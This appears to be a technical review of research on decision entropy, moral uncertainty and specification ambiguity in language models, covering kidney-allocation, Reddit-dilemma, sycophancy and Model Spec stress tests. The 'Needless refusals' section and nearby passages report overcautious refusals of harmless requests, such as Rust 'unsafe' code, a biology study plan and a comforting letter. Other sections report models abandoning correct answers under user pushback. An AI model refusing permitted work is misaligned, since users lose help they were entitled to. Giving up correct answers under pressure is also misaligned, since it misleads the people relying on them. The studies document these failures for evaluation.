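Across all questions, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice. For the eight models compared, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models usually agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but often disagreed when several attributes conflicted. On some of the most contested questions, most models consistently chose the patient that most people rejected.

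A second experiment, which compared eight patient profiles in every possible pair, suggests one reason for this consistency. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour the young, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model that always puts one attribute first has zero decision entropy whenever the patients differ on that attribute, even if everything else favours the patient it rejects.

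Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin to test whether the models were undecided but had no way to express it. People used this option across most of the questions, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than any other model, though still much less often than people. They then replaced the coin flip with other statements, including that both patients deserved the kidney, that they were too similar, and that more information was needed. The wording affected some models, but all the models remained far more decisive than people.

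The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before fine-tuning, none of the models ever chose the coin flip, and afterwards they often did. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they didn't flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

The researchers conclude that the models had not learned when to be undecided. These figures are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because each test compared a model with one person's answer. Suppose people flip a coin on a random 20% of cases and a model does so on a separate random 20%. Then 80% of the model's coin flips will fall on cases where the person chose a patient, even though both flip a coin equally often. A better test would have many people judge each case and check whether the model flips a coin more often on cases where more people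 do.

### Dilemmas on which people disagree

Kidney allocation is an artificial choice for most people, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One dilemma is whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dataset contains 51,776 judgements, or about 32 per dilemma.

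The researchers rewrote the posts to disguise their origin, because models tend to side with the person telling the story and may have seen the originals in training. They then asked ten models, at temperature 1, for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given. They mainly measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

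The average gap between models and people was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The gap was small when at least 90% of people agreed and grew as agreement fell, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most divided dilemmas. Even the best models often gave one dominant answer when people were split.

Any model that always sides with the majority would show this pattern, with a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The growing gap is evidence that the models don't reproduce human disagreement, but it doesn't show that their judgement gets worse on harder dilemmas. When people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 corresponds to an 84–16 split in the models' answers, so the models weren't completely decided. Some of the gap is also due to chance, since two random samples of 32 judgements from the same evenly divided population would differ by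 about 0.10 on average.

Russo and colleagues got the smallest average gap, 0.22, by pooling answers from several models. Pooling adds disagreement between models without making any one of them less certain. Asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not close the gap.

Models also gave less varied reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's. Part of this difference may be because thousands of people wrote the human explanations, while ten models wrote the others, and each model may reuse the same phrases.

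### When indecision is the right answer

The studies above have no answer key for when a model should be undecided. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides one by asking models to judge dilemmas from a character's point of view. The dataset contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine and journalism, each with 11 descriptions of a character's values. The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous" to whether the character would find an action acceptable.

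In some descriptions, the character gives equal weight to the reasons for and against, so the correct answer is "Ambiguous". In others, the character sees both sides but gives priority to one, so the correct answer is "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Correct when the character is torn | Correct when the character leans one way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet | 49% | 94% |
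| Mistral 24B | 62% | 79% |
| Mistral 123B | 63% | 85% |

In the table, models seem to differ partly in how readily they answer "Ambiguous". The two Mistral models did best when the character was torn but worse than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet when the character leaned one way. As with refusals, an evaluator needs both columns to tell whether a model generally avoids calling cases ambiguous or cannot recognise ambiguity.

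The models in this test date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar weakness. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a user's stated preferences leave some pairs of items unranked. On one type of unranked pair, all four models nearly always imposed a ranking by assuming that one attribute took priority. GPT-5.2 also sometimes made the opposite mistake, calling items incomparable when the stated preferences ranked them.

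Lee and colleagues distinguish ambivalence, a conflict within one person, from disagreement among annotators. Their test measures whether a model recognises ambivalence in someone else. Each model answered once at temperature 0, so the results don't measure the entropy of its own decisions. A model could recognise that a character is torn and still answer the dilemma consistently itself, or fail the test while its own answers split evenly.

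### Whether added noise is moral uncertainty

If models are more decided than people, a developer could try to make them less certain. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues did this in *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) by adding random noise to 32 open models while they answered dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas varied along nine dimensions, such as age, number of people, and whether the car swerves or stays on course.

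The noise came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and which developers normally use only during training. Kwon and colleagues applied it to 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. They measured the probabilities of answering "1" and "2" in each scenario. They used the same identity as before to split the total entropy into the average entropy within a scenario, which they call conditional entropy, and the mutual information between scenario and answer.

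Dropout increased total entropy, and nearly all of the increase was in mutual information, while conditional entropy hardly changed. On average, then, dropout made the models' answers differ more from one dilemma to another without making the models less certain about individual dilemmas.

For example, suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of answering "1" in every scenario. After a change, it has a 90% chance of answering "1" in half the scenarios and a 90% chance of answering "2" in the rest.

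| | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| After | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The model is exactly as confident in each scenario as before, but it no longer favours the same label every time. Dropout may have had a similar effect by weakening a tendency to choose one label regardless of the people involved.

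The researchers also measured how closely the models' preferences matched people's. For each of nine dimensions, they estimated how much an attribute such as youth affected the chance of being spared, then computed the distance between the nine estimates for people and the nine for each model. With 10% dropout, this distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. It fell most for Qwen3 1.7B, from 1.81 to 1.30, and fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B. The distance tended to fall more for models whose mutual information rose more.

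Noise can bring a model's choices closer to people's by weakening its strong preferences, so greater agreement is not necessarily a sign of better moral judgement. If an attribute changes people's choices by 20 percentage points and a model's by 60, halving the model's preference reduces the difference from 40 points to 10. Halving also reduces the difference when the model's preference is the opposite of people's. Weaker preferences cannot explain every result, since dropout reversed Qwen3 8B's tendency to save the smaller group. Comparing dropout with a higher temperature would help to separate the effect of weakening from other effects, because raising the temperature weakens preferences without changing which answer is more likely.

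Genuine moral uncertainty should also depend on the question. It should be greater when the considerations are closely balanced and smaller when a new fact settles the matter. In this study, people strongly preferred saving more lives but were much less sure whether the car should swerve. Most models were about equally confident on both. Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions, so a model's entropy depended more on how its developer had built and trained it than on how hard the question was.

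Dropout applies the same rate of noise to every question, so the noise itself carries no information about which dilemmas are hard. The researchers acknowledge that better scores do not guarantee better alignment with human preferences, and that a model should ideally learn moral uncertainty from its training data.

Before each answer, Russo and colleagues' method randomly selects a set of values that people often mention when discussing that topic and asks the model to reason from them. They report that this improved alignment with people by 64.3%. It also makes divided answers easier to interpret, because an evaluator can see which values led to which decision. But this variation imitates a population of people with different priorities, and it doesn't show that the model itself is unsure how to rank those values.

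### Noisy preferences and forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treated variation in a model's choices as noise around an underlying set of values. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They generally sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and presented each pair in both orders.

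They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the value of each outcome varies randomly from one choice to the next. Outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. If the variances add up to 4, the figure drops to 69%. A split can therefore come from outcomes of nearly equal value or from values that fluctuate a lot. One pair of outcomes cannot separate these causes, but many pairs can, because an outcome whose value fluctuates will produce inconsistent choices against a wide range of alternatives.

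Larger models had firmer preferences, and the fitted values predicted their choices more accurately. Their preferences were also less likely to form a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%, so their firmer preferences were not just arbitrary answers to separate questions.

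One objection is that a forced choice between "A" and "B" cannot distinguish indifference (valuing two outcomes equally) from indecision (having no settled way to compare them), because either can produce a 50–50 split. A small improvement to one outcome should decide an indifferent model's choice, but might make no difference to an undecided model.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. The researchers conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Across many models, treating such answers as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted values more accurate.

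This is good evidence that a bias towards one label can exist alongside meaningful preferences. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because $10,000 is more than three times $3,000, and a model that could not compare the car with any amount between $2,000 and $8,000 would have given the same answers. Raising the amount from $3,000 to $3,100 would be a better test, since an indifferent model should then choose the money consistently.

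Another way to answer the objection is to offer more options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as well as choosing a side. When the models compared abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time. In detailed dilemmas, some Mistral models gave a neutral answer in nearly every case, while Llama models still mostly chose a side.

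Forced choices had therefore hidden how often models were neutral. Leaving out neutral answers to the abstract questions also made a model's ranking of values better at predicting its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that many forced answers about abstract values reflected weak preferences or none.

These results differ sharply from those of the kidney study, where models rarely chose an undecided option. The two studies used different models and questions, and "it depends" may be an easier answer to an abstract question about values than to a choice between two patients. Models may also choose "Depends" out of habit. If a model gives that answer almost always or never, we can learn little from it about which questions the model finds hard. Mahajan and colleagues took only one answer to each question, without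 random sampling, so they did not test whether models choose "Depends" on the same questions where their forced choices split.

### Hesitation, disagreement and sampling spread

A 60–40 split can describe one hesitant person, a group of people who disagree, or repeated samples from one model. A hesitant person may choose differently if asked again. A group can be divided even if each member is certain. A split in a model's samples may reflect conflicting values, disagreement among the people who supplied its training data, or the wording of the prompt.

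Most of the comparisons above measure a model's variation across samples against disagreement among people, so finding that models are less divided than people doesn't show that they hesitate less than a typical person. If 74 people firmly favour one answer and 26 firmly favour the other, a model that always gives the first answer is as decided as any of them.

The coin-flip experiment compares hesitation more directly, because people and models could express indecision in the same way. Researchers could also ask the same people again after a delay and compare how often their answers change with how often a model's do. But people may remember their first answers, while a model normally generates each sample without seeing the earlier ones.

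Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people. They argue that users query a single deployed system repeatedly, so what matters is whether its answers match the range of views in the population. The comparison is a reasonable way to study the effects of using a model, whether or not developers should aim for that match, but it doesn't explain why the model's answers vary.

If a model's samples represented the views of different people, showing it several of one person's decisions should help it predict that person's next one. Dickerson and colleagues tried this with kidney decisions, and the models failed to recover individual preferences.

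## Whether divided answers give way more easily to context and pushback

If a divided decision indicates an unsettled value, the model's answer should change more often in response to irrelevant rewording, added context or a user's disagreement when decision entropy is high than when the model always gives the same answer. The earlier test of paraphrased refusal requests couldn't check this, because it took only one response per wording. Studies that measure entropy first have found the predicted pattern on factual questions. The evidence is weaker on moral questions, where models often change answers they had given almost every time.

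### Pushback on questions with right answers

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a two-step test called MUSE. First, a model answers a ten-option question 100 times at temperature 1 (50 times for GPT-5.4), and the researchers calculate its decision entropy from those answers. They then cut the question to four options, let the model choose one, and suggest a fifth option that is always wrong. The model must keep its answer or switch.

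They tested seven models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and averaged the share of answers that switched:

| Task | Zero entropy | Entropy above zero | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

Models switched answers more often when their first answers had varied, but the size of the effect differed greatly. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time at zero entropy and 77% of the time above it. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time in both cases.

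Entropy explains only a small part of the switching. If models had switched as rarely on uncertain questions as on certain ones, the average switch rate would have fallen by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues use "pure sycophancy" for switching at zero entropy, where the model gives in to the user despite being certain. They attribute it to post-training but did not test versions of the models without it.

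Some of the switching above zero entropy may be a response to a more convincing option rather than to pressure, because the four-option question did not include the fifth option. GPT-5.4 switched more often when the suggestion was its most frequent wrong answer from the first step.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two small models. Their confidence strongly predicted which right answers they would abandon after a challenge, yet they still abandoned 11–13% of the right answers they had given with at least 90% confidence. Willingness to change can also be useful. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

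$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Challenging Qwen3-4B's answers to one set of science questions made it more accurate, because it started at 86% accuracy, below the 93% at which gains and losses would cancel out.

None of these tests used value questions. The economics and business questions concern theory, accounting and strategy, and each has a correct answer. An evaluator cannot calculate $c$ and $k$ for a moral question without an agreed answer.

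### Rewording everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the most direct test on moral questions (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026). They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model alter each post in 11 ways. Four other models then judged who was at fault, choosing from five verdicts.

Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than the 8.3% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by retelling the story in the third person, altered 24.3%.

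To test whether entropy predicted these changes, the researchers collected 15 verdicts from every model on each of 200 unaltered posts. They calculated entropy from 14 of the verdicts and counted flips against the remaining one. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the four models. In their statistical fit, the chance of a flip was 15–25% for dilemmas with low entropy (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) and 35–55% for those with high entropy (0.4).

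Resampling could account for most of this difference, which otherwise appears to support the prediction. On this scale, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a 65–35 split between two verdicts. Two independent judgements of the same unaltered post would then differ 45% of the time, which is in the middle of the observed range. At an entropy of 0.05, they would differ only about 3% of the time. Using separate runs for entropy and for the comparison verdict doesn't remove this source of disagreement. The alterations therefore seem to have affected verdicts on dilemmas the models had nearly always judged the same way, but their effect on divided dilemmas is hard to detect.

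The differences between models also count against the prediction. GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy of the four, and only 3.9% of its verdicts changed when the test was repeated. But 39% changed when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. DeepSeek V3 had the highest entropy, and the same move changed 19% of its verdicts.

### When changing the answer is right

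Changing a judgement in response to a relevant fact is *proper sensitivity* rather than instability. Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's alterations are borderline. For example, if a narrator adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the sentence is a rhetorical signal but also evidence of a pattern. The researchers accept that a changed verdict could then be reasonable.

Sauter and Schirmer studied context of this kind. In one of their dilemmas, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added context in three ways:

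- **Consequences:** killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotion:** the hostages' terrified screams can be heard on a recording.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are the decision-maker's own family.

All three made people more likely to break the moral rule, by 8, 11 and 12 percentage points respectively. Most models shifted by 5 to 15 points. Stated consequences had the largest average effect on models, while relationships had the largest effect on people. Of the models, GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often before the researchers added context, but the dilemmas on which it shifted most were only moderately similar to those on which people did (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.50).

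Some models were also overconfident where people were split. On 60% of the 20 surveyed dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models were that divided on at most 20% of the dilemmas, and were often confident even when they disagreed with most people.

Models that were close to evenly split on more dilemmas generally reversed their majority choice more often. Part of this is arithmetic, because a 10-point shift gives an option the majority if a model chose it 45% of the time, but not if the model chose it 20% of the time. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which were rarely close to evenly split but often reversed. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user, some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it once the prompt spelled out the consequences, so their decision entropy was zero both before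 and after.

Sauter and Schirmer interpret such reversals as a genuine change of moral priorities. That is plausible, but they had no control condition with morally irrelevant additions, so their results can't separate sensitivity to consequences from a tendency to change answers when the prompt gets longer or more emphatic. Which of the three additions should matter is also debatable. Many people think family ties justify breaking a rule, while others think a fair judge should ignore them.

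### A clean switch and a coin flip

Pooling a model's decisions across different situations can make a consistent policy look undecided. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid this by scoring decisiveness separately at each level of severity. If $\bar p_j$ is the share of runs in which the model acts at level $j$, and there are $J$ levels, then

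$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$$

Like entropy, the quantity $4\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$ is 0 when the model always makes the same decision and 1 when it is evenly split. A score of 1 therefore means fully decided, and 0 means a coin flip at every level. Here are three invented models that decide whether to intervene in a chemical leak:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | $D$ |
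|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes once the leak is serious | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always intervenes under two of five wordings | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.04 |

The first model intervenes in 60% of all runs. A score based only on that average would be 0.04, almost the same as the coin-flipper's, but scoring each level separately shows that the first model's decisions are completely predictable.

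The third model is just as predictable once the prompt's wording is known, but $D$ averages over wordings, so the model gets almost the same value as the coin-flipper. Libert and colleagues detect this problem with a separate stability score, which is 1 if all wordings give the same rate of action and 0 if they differ as much as possible. The coin-flipper scores 1 and the third model scores close to 0.

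The researchers tested nine models as agents that acted through software tools in three simulated jobs. In one job, the agent monitored a chemical plant. In another, it could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, it answered questions about a financial company's data policy. Each job had five wordings and five levels of severity, and they ran each combination 100 times.

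In the sales job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its recommendation almost completely, favoring the upgrade in 96% of runs when the price was trivial and in 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. In all three jobs, most models' answers either held steady or shifted in one direction as severity rose. But in the data-policy job, six of the nine models had a decisiveness score below 0.2, so they gave opposite answers to the same prompt almost half the time.

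Wording had a large effect too. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one job changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points at a single level of severity. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under another. If either prompt had been repeated, the entropy of the answers would have been close to zero.

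Results also varied between jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall on the chemical leak and 0.21 on data policy. Three jobs are too few to rank the models, but they do show that a steady decision in one setting doesn't reliably predict a steady decision in another.

### Decided answers that move

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether models change their moral judgements less in response to opposing arguments when they are more confident in them. They had eight models rate 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). They then reminded each model of its rating and gave it an argument for a rating on the opposite side of the scale.

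Initial confidence significantly predicted whether a model moved to the suggested rating in only one of the seven models for which the effect could be estimated. The estimates were imprecise, so they could have missed a modest effect. The distance between the usual and suggested ratings mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual rating 98% of the time on average, but an argument for a rating two points away cut the probability of its usual rating by 54 percentage points. When the suggested rating was at least four points away, the model almost never adopted it.

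Such movement could be a proper response to a good argument. The source of an answer is a weaker reason to change. Wang and Koch also tested its effect by planting a rating the model had not preferred and varying the stated source. GPT-4o favoured the planted rating over its original one 91% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13% and 8%. Both models were among the most confident before they saw a planted rating, so their confidence did not predict the difference.

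A model can also become more consistent without becoming harder to sway. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue well about moral dilemmas. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%), and it was about as likely as before to side with whichever party told the story.

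Libert and colleagues also tested whether models respond to context that should affect their choice. They added facts and permissions that made one option better for everyone involved, then counted how often the model chose it. On the data-policy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been fully decided in favour of disclosing the details. With the added context, it chose the better option only about 72% of the time, and sometimes insisted on disclosure even after learning that the internal documents contained errors. GPT-5.4 had been divided on the original job but chose the better option every time.

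Studies of value questions have therefore found both high and low entropy alongside very different responses to change:

| Starting point | Response to a change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | Moves with wording | Llama 3.3 on data policy (Libert and colleagues) |
| Divided | Moves relatively little | Mistral 7B, which reversed less often than two more decided models built on the same base (Sauter and Schirmer) |
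| Divided | Moves correctly when new facts settle the case | GPT-5.4 on data policy (Libert and colleagues) |
| Decided | Moves for an irrelevant reason | GPT-4.1 when its instructions moved (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) |
| Decided | Mostly ignores an irrelevant cue | GPT-5.4 when told of a false earlier answer (Wang and Koch) |
| Decided | Sometimes fails to move when it should | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data policy (Libert and colleagues) |

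A developer who looked only at entropy on the data-policy job would try to fix GPT-5.4 and leave Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, even though only GPT-5.4 responded correctly to the new facts. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) proposes a broader test of this kind. It applies the same social pressure to factual and moral answers, and compares how models respond when the pressure would improve an answer with how they respond when it would make the answer worse.

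## Disagreement among readers of one rule as a test of the rule

If a specification leaves a value question open, competent readers should disagree about what it requires. Researchers can test this by asking several readers whether a finished response complies with one written rule. A model may refuse a request half the time for reasons other than an unclear rule, such as uncertainty about the user or a randomly sampled opening phrase. Readers of a finished conversation all have the same facts, so any disagreement is more likely to be about the rule. This makes reader disagreement the most direct test of whether a value is underdetermined.

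The readers in these studies are mostly language models. They often disagree, sometimes because a developer's rules contradict each other. But readers also differ in their habits and priorities, and they can agree more about a rule because it requires less.

Some evidence suggests that models can stand in for human readers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with people who labelled texts for 14 studies. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. The models also disagreed with one another much more on those texts.

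### Questions that set two values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for gaps in specifications by writing questions that force a choice between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a user's question in which the two values conflict, plus two versions, one leaning strongly towards each value. In one question, the user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The process produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

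Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour), then placed every model's response on it. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement among a set of models $M$ on scenario $x$ is

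$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(\{r_i^v\}_{i\in M}\right)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose five models score 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 on one value and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on the other. The standard deviations are 1.96 and 0.49, so the disagreement is 1.96. The researchers called a scenario high-disagreement at 1.5 or above, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios divided most of the models.

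Models from different companies follow different rules, so their disagreement is a poor test of any one rule. Disagreement among the five OpenAI models is a better test because they share the Model Spec. But the researchers judged all five against the April 2025 version, which may differ from the rules OpenAI used to train each one.

### When every model fails the same specification

To check compliance, Zhang and colleagues gave the whole Model Spec to three judge models: Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge labelled a response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and a response failed if most judges chose one of the last two labels. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

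The researchers argue that if the rules allow any acceptable response, five very different responses should include at least one. When all five fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. They found this problem with the principle "assume best intentions" and the specification's safety restrictions. If a user asks for information that is risky but useful for legitimate research, answering can violate the restrictions, and refusing fails to assume good intentions. The specification doesn't list the particular risks in these scenarios, so it doesn't settle which principle should take priority.

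However, much of the increase in total failures may just reflect harder questions:

| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five failed | All five failed, as a share of scenarios with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% | about 5% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | about 6% |

Among cases where at least one model failed, all five failed at nearly the same rate in both groups. Disagreement was therefore a good predictor of where models broke the rules, but only weak evidence that the rules were impossible to follow.

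The rules can also have a problem that produces no disagreement. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, apparently out of concern for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argue that this violates the specification, under which models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. It includes an example in which a model should help a tobacco company without moralising. The principles conflict here, but every model resolved the conflict in the same way.

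In other cases, responses differed but all complied with the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The researchers regard this as a lack of detail in the specification, although a developer might reasonably leave such choices open.

### Moderate agreement and single responses

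The three judges did not apply the specification in the same way either. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of responses on average, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judges flagged 40% of responses on average, and judges flagging at random at that rate would agree $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$ of the time. This gives a kappa of $(0.72-0.52)/0.48$, or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

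Because the judges agree only moderately, the main result is sensitive to the voting rule. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, all five models fail in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%.

The judges' disagreements are also evidence about the specification, because all three judged the same response against the same text. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the curriculum compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. The specification could settle this by stating whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation like this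 one.

The disagreement between the twelve responding models is harder to interpret because the researchers used one response from each model per scenario, so random variation within a model counts as disagreement between models. They report no repeated sampling and no temperature. If five identical models each had an even chance of giving a response that scores 1 or 5, the scenario would exceed the 1.5 cut-off unless all five responses matched. It would therefore count as high-disagreement 94% of the time.

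Random variation cannot explain all the differences between models. Over thousands of scenarios, enough for sampling noise to average out, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than other models, while OpenAI's models more often favoured efficiency. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could come from pretraining data or training methods as well as from gaps in the specification.

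### Needless refusals

High disagreement also helped the researchers find unnecessary refusals. In one case, a user asked for a plan for studying synthetic biology. Claude 4 Opus refused, which the researchers blame on a safety classifier that Anthropic had deployed with it. In another, a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word refers to a standard feature. Several larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

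Three Claude models also declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father, a refusal the researchers call over-conservative. For the Rust and biology requests, the disagreement showed a fault in the reader rather than the rule. A developer would fix these refusals by correcting the classifier or the training, since rewriting the specification would do little.

Other refusals do suggest a missing rule. When a user asked for a viral meme to attract teenagers to vaping, some models refused and others produced a meme about quitting. The researchers argue that specifications need clearer guidance on which response is better.

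### Five readers and 56 rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement for each rule separately in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and took conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged whether each response complied with each rule.

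The researchers computed the entropy of the five verdicts. With five readers and two possible verdicts, this is 0 bits if they all agree, 0.72 if they split 4–1 and 0.97 if they split 3–2. Each model used greedy decoding, so the measure contains little sampling noise, but a "yes" to which a model gave a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one to which it gave 0.99.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. This threshold is easy to reach. If five readers each independently departed from the obvious verdict 13% of the time, they would not be unanimous about half the time.

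Some rules produced far more disagreement. A rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and protection against discrimination divided the panel in 94% of conversations, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a model helps with a spreadsheet, one reader may decide that it broke the rule by not mentioning equality, while another may decide that the rule doesn't apply.

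Anthropic wrote the original rules for choosing the better of two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements that every response must meet. This change may have made the rules more ambiguous. A rule to prefer the response that best supports equality does no harm when neither response concerns equality, but if every response must support equality, it is unclear whether an unrelated response complies. The results therefore show that the adapted rules are ambiguous, but may overstate how ambiguous the original rules would have been in training.

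### Telling readers how to read

The first remedy that He and colleagues tested was to give every reader the same method of interpretation without changing the rule. They adapted 12 strategies from principles that American courts use to interpret statutes. For example, a narrow reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. Under "negative implication", readers assume that anything missing from a list was left out deliberately.

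They tried the strategies on the five rules that had divided the panel most. The table gives the average entropy for each:

| The response must… | No strategy | Most effective strategy | Least effective strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
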